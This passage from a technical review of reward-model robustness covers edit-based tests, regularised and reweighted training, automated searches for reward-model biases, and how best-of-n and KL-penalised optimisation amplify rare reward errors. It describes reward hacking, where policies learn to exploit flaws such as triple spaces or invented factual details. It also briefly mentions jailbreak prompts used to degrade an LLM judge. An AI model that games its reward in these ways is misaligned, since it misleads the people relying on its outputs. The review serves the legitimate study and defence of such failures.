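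| Add a random Twitter handle to each text | 92% | 90% |
| Swap neighbouring letters in half the words | 91% | 84% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the answer formats of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Replace letters with identical-looking characters | 90% | 59% |
| Label each line of the correct code "# bad" and each line of the wrong code "# good" | 93% | 22% |
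| Add the wrong code after the correct code, and the reverse | 93% | 15% |

Guessing would score 50%. The false comments caused the largest drop, from 96% to 10%, in a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Larger models had serious failures too. A language-model judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% when a jailbreak prompt, written to make chatbots ignore their safety rules, surrounded the request.

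The format swap exposes a flaw in the benchmark as well as in the models. In the original mathematical pairs, the chosen solution always puts its final answer in a box and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can get these pairs right by detecting the box. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard reward model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

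Some drops are not clearly errors. The paraphrases come from a language model told to keep the meaning completely the same, and Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of equivalence. In one of their published examples, a prompt asks for two ocean species. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one lists three, sharks, whales and dolphins. After a program converts the text to speech and back, the chosen response reads "Dolphin in Shark." and the rejected one lists "sharps, whales and dolphins". The rejected response now names two real animals, so it isn't clear which response is better.

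The identical-looking characters don't raise this doubt, since a reader can't see the difference. The code edits raise it to some extent. They leave the program's output unchanged, but a person who wants readable code could reasonably object to a correct function with "# bad" on every line.

Accuracy can also hide changes in ranking. Adding "# bad" to every line of both responses raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 70% to 91%. At least a fifth of its rankings must have changed, although the edit gave the model no information about which response was better. The robustness score treats this as a negative drop, which rates better than no change. It would be a failure if the score counted ranking changes in both directions.

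### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases

A developer can also build the expected invariance into training. Wu and colleagues started from HelpSteer2, where people rated individual responses, and had a language model paraphrase each response y as ỹ. If s is the human rating, the loss for each response is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises a score that misses the rating, and the second, weighted by α = 10, penalises a gap between the scores for the original and its paraphrase. If the rating is 3.0 and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7, the terms are 0.04 and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so training acts almost entirely to close the gap.

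The second term alone has a useless solution. A model that gives every response the same score passes every invariance test perfectly. It would also pass CheckList's test with "You are lame.", which only forbids the score from rising. To catch such a model, a directional test has to require an actual fall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless, and therefore also report accuracy:

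| RewardBench subset | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, transformed pairs | Regularised model, original pairs | Regularised model, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy shrank in every subset, and on Chat Hard it roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the regularised model was worse on both the original and the transformed pairs, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs. This is a mild version of the constant-score problem, and anyone looking only at the drop would have mistaken it for progress.

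In the other three subsets, accuracy on the transformed pairs did rise. The regularised model was also better at selecting responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, a language-model judge preferred the regularised model's pick in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also generated the training paraphrases, so it wasn't fully independent of the method. When the researchers compared only responses of nearly equal length, the regularised model's picks still won 52% to 58% of comparisons.

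### Reducing the weight of sensitive pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much a reward model should learn from each preference pair. They change the presentation of the chosen response, for example by removing headings, repetition or flattering phrases, and leave the prompt and the rejected response alone. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit, they calculate

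margin change = |m − m′|

flip indicator = 1 if m′ < 0, and 0 otherwise

The sensitivity s of a pair is its average margin change plus μ times its average flip indicator, where μ sets the penalty for flips. The weight of the pair in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.9, a margin of 0.3. Without its headings the chosen response scores 1.1, and without its repetition it scores 0.8:

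| Edit | New margin | Margin change | Flip indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove headings | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Remove repetition | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With μ = 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the weight is 0.5. The pair's loss falls from 0.55 to 0.28, so the model learns half as much from it. The method recalculates the weights during training because a pair's sensitivity can change as the model changes.

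The indicator can be 1 even when the original margin is negative. If the margin is −0.5 both before and after an edit, nothing has flipped, but the pair still loses weight. The method therefore also gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, whatever the reason. Some of those labels may be mistakes, so part of the benefit could come from ignoring bad labels rather than reducing sensitivity to presentation.

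Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons present the wrong response more elaborately than the right one. On these comparisons, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed, going from 91.3% to 91.1%. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

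The timing of the test made a large difference. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard comparisons, below the 41.3% it scored with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which features to rely on, so its reactions to edits are a poor guide to which pairs will later cause trouble. The result also suggests that sensitivity depends on the model and its stage of training, and that a list of "bad" pairs made for one model may harm another.

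Simple rules generate the edits, and automatic checks discard doubtful ones. An edited chat response must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, while an edited mathematical response must share at least 85% and keep every number. These checks would not catch a deleted "not". The rules also treat formatting as irrelevant to quality, although people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred structured responses. When formatting makes an explanation clearer, a lower weight removes some legitimate evidence of what people want.

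### Combining edits that matter with edits that do not

A model trained only to ignore edits may become insensitive to real changes in quality, so it helps to also train it on edits that should change its score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes one such method, Crome. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. An answer with improved accuracy should score higher than the original, which should score higher than a version with reduced accuracy.

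For edits that shouldn't matter, Crome keeps the answers and changes the question. One example pairs two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, with a question about programming for two types of serial cable. Neither answer helps with the new question, so Crome labels the pair a tie in its training data. The original answers may differ in length, tone and format, and no one has to list those differences in advance.

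If Δ is the margin between two answers, the two losses are

loss when the first answer should win = −log σ(Δ)

loss for a tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0. It rises to 0.81 at a margin of 1 and 1.13 at a margin of 2, whichever answer scores higher. A model that gives every answer the same score would minimise the tie loss, but its loss on each directional pair would be 0.69, compared with 0.13 for a margin of 2 in the correct direction.

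The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions:

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, model that reads both answers together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, model that scores each answer separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
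| reWordBench, reproduced by the researchers | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Pairs where the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The largest gains come from a model that reads both answers together. With a standard reward model, which scores one answer at a time, Crome scored 2.0 points higher than RRM on RewardBench but 3.3 points lower on Chat Hard. The RewardBench 2 average also hides large differences between categories. Crome scored about 9 points higher than RRM on both factuality and safety, but about 6 points lower on precise instruction following and 4 lower on mathematics.

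In best-of-n selection with 32 candidates, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than RRM's in 45.5% of cases, worse in 22.0%, and tied in the rest.

The tie label assumes that two answers to the wrong question are equally good. Even if both are useless, people could still prefer the polite one to the rude one, or the harmless one to the dangerous one. A reward model could also satisfy the tie loss by learning to recognise when neither answer fits the question, while still rewarding length whenever an answer does fit. The gain on shorter correct answers makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, since those answers fit their questions. The directional pairs may account for some of that gain, but the researchers found that adding ties improved robustness over directional pairs alone.

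*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also tests paraphrases as the neutral examples, but gives two reasons for doubting them: a rewrite can accidentally change the quality of an answer, and paraphrases vary in fewer ways than the responses a reward model later has to score. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from a third method, which rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one and labels the two a tie.

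### Whether training carries over to other edits

A reward model that passes a test after training on the same kind of edit may have learned only to handle that edit. Something similar happened with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which became much better at matching prompts to responses but barely improved in ordinary accuracy.

Wu and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained their model only on paraphrases, but on Chat its average drop on the other transformations still fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. The benefit was sometimes larger for types of edit absent from its training. On Chat Hard, the drop on other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, but the drop on paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. This may be because the responses in each Chat Hard pair differ subtly and paraphrasing blurs the difference. If so, no training could completely remove the drop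 on paraphrases.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding edit rules for mathematics raised accuracy by 1.2 points on mathematical comparisons and 0.1 on code. Adding rules for code instead raised accuracy by 0.7 points on code and 0.1 on mathematics. Accuracy on safety also rose, by 1.6 points with the mathematics rules and 0.8 with the code rules, so the gains weren't limited to the subject the rules covered. These differences are small and don't establish how far the effects of such training spread.

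Crome's results show how an average can hide a failure. In the main comparison, Crome raised accuracy on 21 of 23 transformations, but accuracy fell by 31.1 points when wrong code was added after correct code, or correct code after wrong code. The training data did not directly cover that case. For evidence of general robustness, developers therefore need to keep whole families of edits out of training, not just individual examples, and report results for each family.

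### Why a flip rate needs a paraphrase baseline

The gender-swap experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that a flip rate means little without a paraphrase baseline. The baseline also has to match the size of the edit. In another experiment, they paraphrased descriptions of patients and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. Of the answers, 6% flipped when the paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% flipped when they changed 60%. An edit would therefore look harmless compared with a much larger paraphrase and important compared with a much smaller one. To avoid this, they measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed and request a paraphrase that changes a similar share.

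Running the same prompt several times is a weaker control than the paraphrase baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the targeted edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when the edit was compared with paraphrases instead. Repeated runs would be even less useful for most reward models, because the same text gets practically the same score each time and almost any edit would change the score by more than that noise.

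A strict baseline could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tested a case where the answer obviously should change. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of answers from the smaller of two models and 96% from the larger, far above the paraphrase rate. Subtler effects are harder to detect. If some paraphrases change the meaning, they raise the baseline that a targeted edit has to exceed. A null result means that the edit had no more effect than those paraphrases, which is weaker than showing that it had no effect.

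A flip rate can also miss a small but consistent effect. Yang and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in the larger model. These log-odds varied so widely between biographies that the swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing. But the direction was consistent, and a regression on the signed changes easily detected the effect.

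These experiments tested language models' answers, but reward models need the same control. Zhou and Li's finding that rewording a prompt often reorders four responses shows that harmless edits affect rankings there too. Reward scores also make it easy to use the signed change instead of the flip rate. Suppose a tester makes four responses less polite and, separately, paraphrases them to the same extent:

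| Response | Score change, less polite | Score change, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average with sign | −0.40 | −0.05 |

Judged only by the size of the changes, politeness matters no more than wording. When the signs are included, only the changes from the paraphrases nearly cancel out, so the estimated effect of politeness is −0.40 − (−0.05) = −0.35. A real test would need many more responses to rule out chance, and its estimate would still include the effect of any off-target changes that only the politeness edits make.

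## How little of the response space an edited test set covers

Anyone who builds an edited test has to choose the edits, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Suppose a response is 500 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible responses of that length is

100,000^500 = 10^2500

Even the versions that differ from one response by a token or two are very numerous. The times below assume a reward model that scores 1,000 responses a second:

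| Change to the response | Possible versions | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one token | 5 × 10^7 | 14 hours |
| Replace two tokens | About 10^15 | About 40,000 years |

A human editor working at the original contrast-set project's rate of about 1,000 items a week would need about 960 years to write and label every one-token variant of a single response.

### Why the count alone proves little

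Almost all of these strings are nonsense. Replacing a random token in an explanation of photosynthesis usually produces a word that doesn't fit, and a policy is unlikely to write the result. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. A film review of 200 tokens has 10^1000 possible versions, yet a few hundred edited reviews were enough to expose a weakness.

Small tests can work because a model tends to make the same kind of error on many similar responses. If a reward model overrates flattery, a few dozen flattering responses will probably reveal it. But the test has to include some flattery, so which responses are in the sample matters more than how many possible responses exist.

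Sampling theory supports this. As with an opinion poll, the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Let p be the share of responses on which the reward model fails. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent random responses is

(1 − p)^n

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.003, this is about 0.05. A tester who finds no failures in 1,000 random responses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, even if there are 10^2500 possible responses.

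But the bound applies only to the distribution the responses came from. Suppose a reward model overrates text with three spaces between words, and ordinary chatbots write such text once in a million responses. A random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The 0.3% bound is correct for ordinary chatbots but doesn't apply to a policy that has learned to triple its spaces. A policy can learn this because optimisation selects for rare errors.

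A contrast set doesn't justify even the 0.3% bound, because its editors choose the items by judgement instead of drawing them at random. Edits of the same pivot are also not independent, so 1,000 items made from 250 pivots provide less information than 1,000 independent responses would. A tester could get a valid bound by drawing pivots at random and editing them all by the same procedure, but the bound would apply only to the edits that this procedure produces.

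### Evidence of failure but not of success

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can't confirm that a model is right throughout a neighbourhood, because annotators can't label every input near a pivot. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper bound on the share of neighbourhoods where the model is right throughout. If a model passes 80% of its contrast sets, the true share is at most 80% and could be much lower. Gardner and colleagues also point out that ordinary test sets and adversarial examples have the same limitation.

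Low coverage is a bigger problem for reward models, partly because nobody knows what a complete set of edits would cover. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset makers to begin by listing the phenomena that characterise the task. For parsing, the list might include which word a prepositional phrase belongs to and how much of a sentence an "and" joins. They don't expect even experts to find every gap this way, but the list gives editors a reasonable place to start. No comparable list exists for what makes a good answer to an open-ended request.

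Gardner and colleagues tighten their upper bound by drawing pivots from the ordinary test set. But a policy's responses change during training, so a high pass rate around the old responses is weaker evidence about the new ones.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Complete coverage is possible if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. They repeated this for the "best" and "worst" thing ever.

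The models differed more than their similar purposes would suggest. Two came from the same developer, but the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to code fragments. But the Llama model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "jihadists" and above only the code fragment ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected responses of training data. A tester who edited answers only for length or politeness would have missed the low score for "homosexuals".

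The complete scores also showed that all ten models tended to score more frequent words higher as the "best" thing ever. Positive words are also more common in English, which explains much of that result. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but was present in eight for "worst".

Scoring every answer doesn't show which scores are wrong, because nobody has labelled all 128,000 answers. As an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. They scored more than 7,000 of these topics with the models and compared the models' rankings with the users'. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between the models and the users, and 0.55 between pairs of models. Users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The site's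 users are not a representative sample and they see pictures as well as words, so the 0.29 is only a rough guide to how wrong the models are.

The method covers only very short answers because each extra token multiplies the number of answers to score. The Gemma vocabulary allows 6.6 × 10^10 two-token answers, which would take two years to score at 1,000 a second. Three-token answers would take more than 500,000 years. For longer answers, the researchers therefore used an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time, guided by the reward model's gradients. It can find answers with very high or very low scores, but they may not be the most extreme ones.

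Even a complete list of one-token scores would not show that the small Gemma model gives higher scores to some longer answers with stray formatting, or that it scores some ungrammatical, enthusiastic text highly. The best single token scored 4.6, but the guided search found that "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, one of the highest-scoring answers ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

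The one-token search also covers every answer but not every prompt. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 54 versions of the question. On the positive versions, models built on Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models built on Gemma gave higher rankings to words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training.

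To make that second comparison, the researchers needed a way to deal with nonsense. They first took the difference between the log-probabilities that two language models assign to each token, but some of the largest differences belonged to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce as an answer. They therefore weighted each difference by the token's average probability. If p is its probability in one model and q its probability in the other, the measure is

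½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10^−12 in the first model and 10^−9 in the second, while "Freedom" has 0.1 and 0.4. The unweighted difference in log-probability is 6.9 for the junk token and 1.4 for "Freedom". After weighting, it is about 0.000000003 for the junk token and 0.35 for "Freedom". A tester could similarly weight a reward model's errors by how likely a policy is to write each response. But the right probabilities are those of the policy after training, which doesn't exist yet when the tester checks the reward model.

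### Attributes missing from the list

For longer responses, testers usually choose a list of attributes, such as length or politeness, and make many edits for each. More edits improve the estimates for those attributes but give no information about attributes left off the list. This is true even if the list is fairly long, like the 15 attributes that Jiang, Bewley and colleagues used to look for preference flips.

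Testing for a fixed list of biases does find problems, but a wider search tends to find more. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 types of bias and reports that even strong reward models are highly susceptible to several of them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines five high-quality reward models and finds that familiar problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. It also finds new problems, including a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

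Several groups have therefore tried to find biases without naming them in advance. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted recurring features from more than 27,000 pairs of responses and used them to predict the choices of three language-model judges. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to look for unknown biases in such judges.

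These methods also have gaps, because they can find only features they can express. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that predict which response in a pair is preferred. It found such features in every subset of *RewardBench 2* except precise instruction following, where none of 95 candidates passed the statistical checks. That subset may contain no surface pattern, or it may contain one that the method can't express, and the result would be the same either way.

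### A search that invents its own candidates

Wang and colleagues built a method that searches a reward model for biases, starting from the model's own scores. They call an attribute a bias if adding it to a response raises the reward on average but makes a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the response. They use the judge in place of people because consulting people at every step would be too expensive.

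The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for the assistant's opinion on politicians, and had language models turn each one into a set of prompts. For each topic, the search then runs as follows:

1. Six open language models write responses to the prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring responses and proposes attributes that might explain the difference. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it won't simply list the famous ones.
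3. A rewriter adds each attribute to a batch of responses. The search records the average change in reward and how often the judge prefers the edited version.
4. The most promising attributes survive, and a language model writes four variations of each.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, for five rounds of testing in all.

The researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriters, then removed duplicates and kept only those that people would find undesirable. They targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on *RewardBench 2* at the time.

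This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" and claiming to have searched for information about an event that never happened. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The test counted an effect only if it appeared with at least two of the three rewriters.

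The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words, which emerged from the prompts about politics. The table shows how the search arrived at it:

| Attribute | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
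| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.41 predicts that 60% of people would prefer the version with triple spaces, but the judge preferred it 3% of the time. When the researchers tried the edit on all 20 topics, they found the preference on most conversational prompts that called for plain text.

The discovery involved a good deal of luck. None of the ordinary responses the researchers checked had triple spaces, so randomly sampling such responses would not have revealed the preference. The search found it because one response contained a typo, which led the language model to propose typographical errors. The reward model penalised those errors, and it penalised repeated words even more. A search that immediately dropped every penalised attribute would have abandoned typographical errors before it reached spacing. Wang and colleagues'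 filter removes at most 40% of the candidates in a round for low reward, so an unpromising idea can stay in the search long enough to lead to a better one.

A second, more worrying finding came from prompts about plausible events that never happened, where the search proposed adding an uncited quotation from a named official. One original response was a single sentence saying that the model couldn't verify a rumour about the game Elden Ring. The edited version added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes." The search had found only a special case, but researchers reading the results suspected a broader bias. They tested it directly by having the rewriters add specific, subtly false details about the invented events. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, a margin that predicts 93% of people would prefer the version with invented details, but the judge preferred that version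 only 15.6% of the time.

Some of the other candidates may partly reflect length. In several of the published examples, the original response is a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that," and the rewriter adds a sentence suggesting a mental health professional. The rewriter is instructed to keep the length about the same, but an extra sentence more than doubles a reply this short. The original responses also come from older models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a stronger policy would probably write different ones.

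### What the search could have missed

Thirteen topics produced no candidates, but the reward model may still have biases there. To measure how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model and checked whether the language model would propose them. The planted attributes were section headers, lists, and openings like "Sure". The language model could identify the attribute even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted effect. How often the attribute appeared in the sampled responses mattered more. The search worked best when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and it often failed when nearly all or nearly none had it. These estimates are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

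The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but that other biases likely remain. The first conclusion is reasonable for the topics they tried. However, the planted attributes were simple enough to detect with a text pattern, and a bias towards subtly bad reasoning could be much harder to put into words.

The choice of prompts also limits the search. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but showed no general preference for lists. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A tester who used only the broad mixture would have missed the preference for lists, and 20 handwritten topics presumably leave other such preferences undiscovered.

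### Writing an explanation for each pair

*RewardExplainer* tries to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. A language model, the explainer, describes in a short phrase something that the higher-scoring response does and the other does not. A rewriter then edits both responses to test this explanation. The add check passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and the remove check passes if removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its score.

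One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed explanation is that the better response answers the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both results fit this explanation, but the first edit changed more than the order. The weaker response had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, and the new sentence also made it clearer and more accurate.

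The explainers learned from the results of such checks. They first imitated explanations written by GPT-4o, and further training then taught them to favour explanations that passed both checks over ones that did not. The comparison below uses 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. For the fixed list, GPT-4o chose three of Jiang, Bewley and colleagues' attributes for each pair. The figures are the share of explanations that passed both checks:

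| Reward model | Fixed list | Free explanations from GPT-4o | Trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Letting GPT-4o write its own explanations accounts for at least half of the improvement over the fixed list in every row. That supports the view that a fixed list misses much of what affects the scores, but some of the list's attributes are also hard to add with a small edit. "Clarity" is much harder to add in a few words than "answers the question first". The rewriter may return nothing when it can't find a suitable change, which probably explains many of the fixed list's failures on FsfairX. The list passed the add check there only 27% of the time, while an edit that moved the score up or down at random would pass half the time.

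The trained explainers also had an advantage, since they learned from the same kind of check that the researchers used to evaluate them. Even so, more than half of their explanations failed at least one check. The checks are also lenient, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts.

Passing both checks shows that the reward model responds to a behaviour, but doesn't show that it should. For example, one prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which gives v = −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and arrives at 24, while the lower-scoring one just states 4, so both are wrong. The explainer correctly identifies that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step explanations, and this finding passes both checks.

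To find biases, the researchers kept only explanations from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six behaviours. Some, such as padding, were familiar. Others, such as restating the user's details and adding precise-sounding ranges of uncertainty, would be easy to overlook. But the explainer compares two existing responses, so it is unlikely to reveal a preference for something that neither contains, such as triple spaces.

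The researchers then trained each reward model to prefer good responses over worse ones that had these behaviours added. On the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 after the same amount of training on ordinary preference data. On a second benchmark, for reward hacking, it rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but ordinary data brought it to 76.2. For the Skywork model, the targeted data beat ordinary data by less than half a point on both benchmarks.

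## How a policy finds errors that a test set misses

Wang and colleagues needed a purpose-built search to discover that a reward model favours triple spaces. Optimising a policy is also a search, because it makes high-scoring responses more common whatever the reason for their scores. An error too rare to appear in a test set can therefore end up in much of the policy's output.

### One bad response in 1,000

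Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses to a prompt is bad but scores higher than all the good ones. The probability that a test of 1,000 random responses contains no bad response is

0.999^1000 = 0.37

Best-of-1,000 also draws 1,000 random responses, and it returns a bad one if any of them is bad, which happens 63% of the time.

A test and best-of-n selection are equally likely to encounter the error. One mistake in 1,000 still gives a test accuracy of 99.9%, but it makes best-of-n return the bad response and discard the 999 good ones.

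| Responses drawn per prompt | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The risk looks modest for one round of rejection sampling with the 10 to 30 candidates that Lambert mentions, but it grows sharply with a second round. If the policy learns to exactly reproduce the responses selected in a first round of best-of-30, 3.0% of its responses are bad, and a second round of best-of-30 returns a bad response 59% of the time, the same rate as one round of best-of-900.

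### How far best-of-n moves the output

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Ordinary sampling makes every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. Taking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. Among these, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

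*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the n draws are almost certain to be different texts with different scores. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, keeping that bound below 0.01 requires a δ of at most about 5 in a billion. Long responses will usually meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. The error hardly matters in the example above. Even if the bad response is always the same text, with a probability of 0.001, the exact value is 5.88 nats as long as every other response is very unlikely.

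Policies with the same KL of 5.9 nats can differ in which responses they write more often. With best-of-1,000, some of the KL comes from favouring the better ones among the good responses. A policy whose entire 5.9 nats came from writing the bad responses more often could raise their share to about 90%.

### Multiplying probabilities by the reward

When reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy has a known formula:

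π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, the formula depends on their size.

Suppose that an error occurs in one response in 10,000 and scores 5 points above every other response, all of which have the same score. A random test of 1,000 responses would miss it 90% of the time. The optimal policy depends on β:

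| β | Factor exp(5/β) | Share of responses with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 4.9 × 10^8 | More than 99.99% |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 turns the error from an occasional problem into the usual response. A larger reward advantage easily makes up for an error's rarity. An error ten times as rare reaches the same share of responses if its reward advantage is 2.3β larger, or 1.15 points at β = 0.5.

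The invented details that Wang and colleagues tested raised the reward by 2.52 on average. At β = 0.5, an increase of that size multiplies the likelihood of a response with the details, relative to the same response without them, by 154.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. A policy learns from the responses it samples. An error with a probability of one in 10,000 should appear about ten times in 100,000 samples, but an error with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear unless training first makes similar responses more common.

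### When a KL penalty fails

The penalty's effectiveness also depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that one response in a million scores 1,000 and the rest average 0. A policy that writes the extreme responses 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, yet its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1,000 would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

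In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. They also prove that if the errors have a light tail and don't depend on quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has a light tail and no maximum. They acknowledge that real errors probably do depend on quality, so the second result may not apply in practice.

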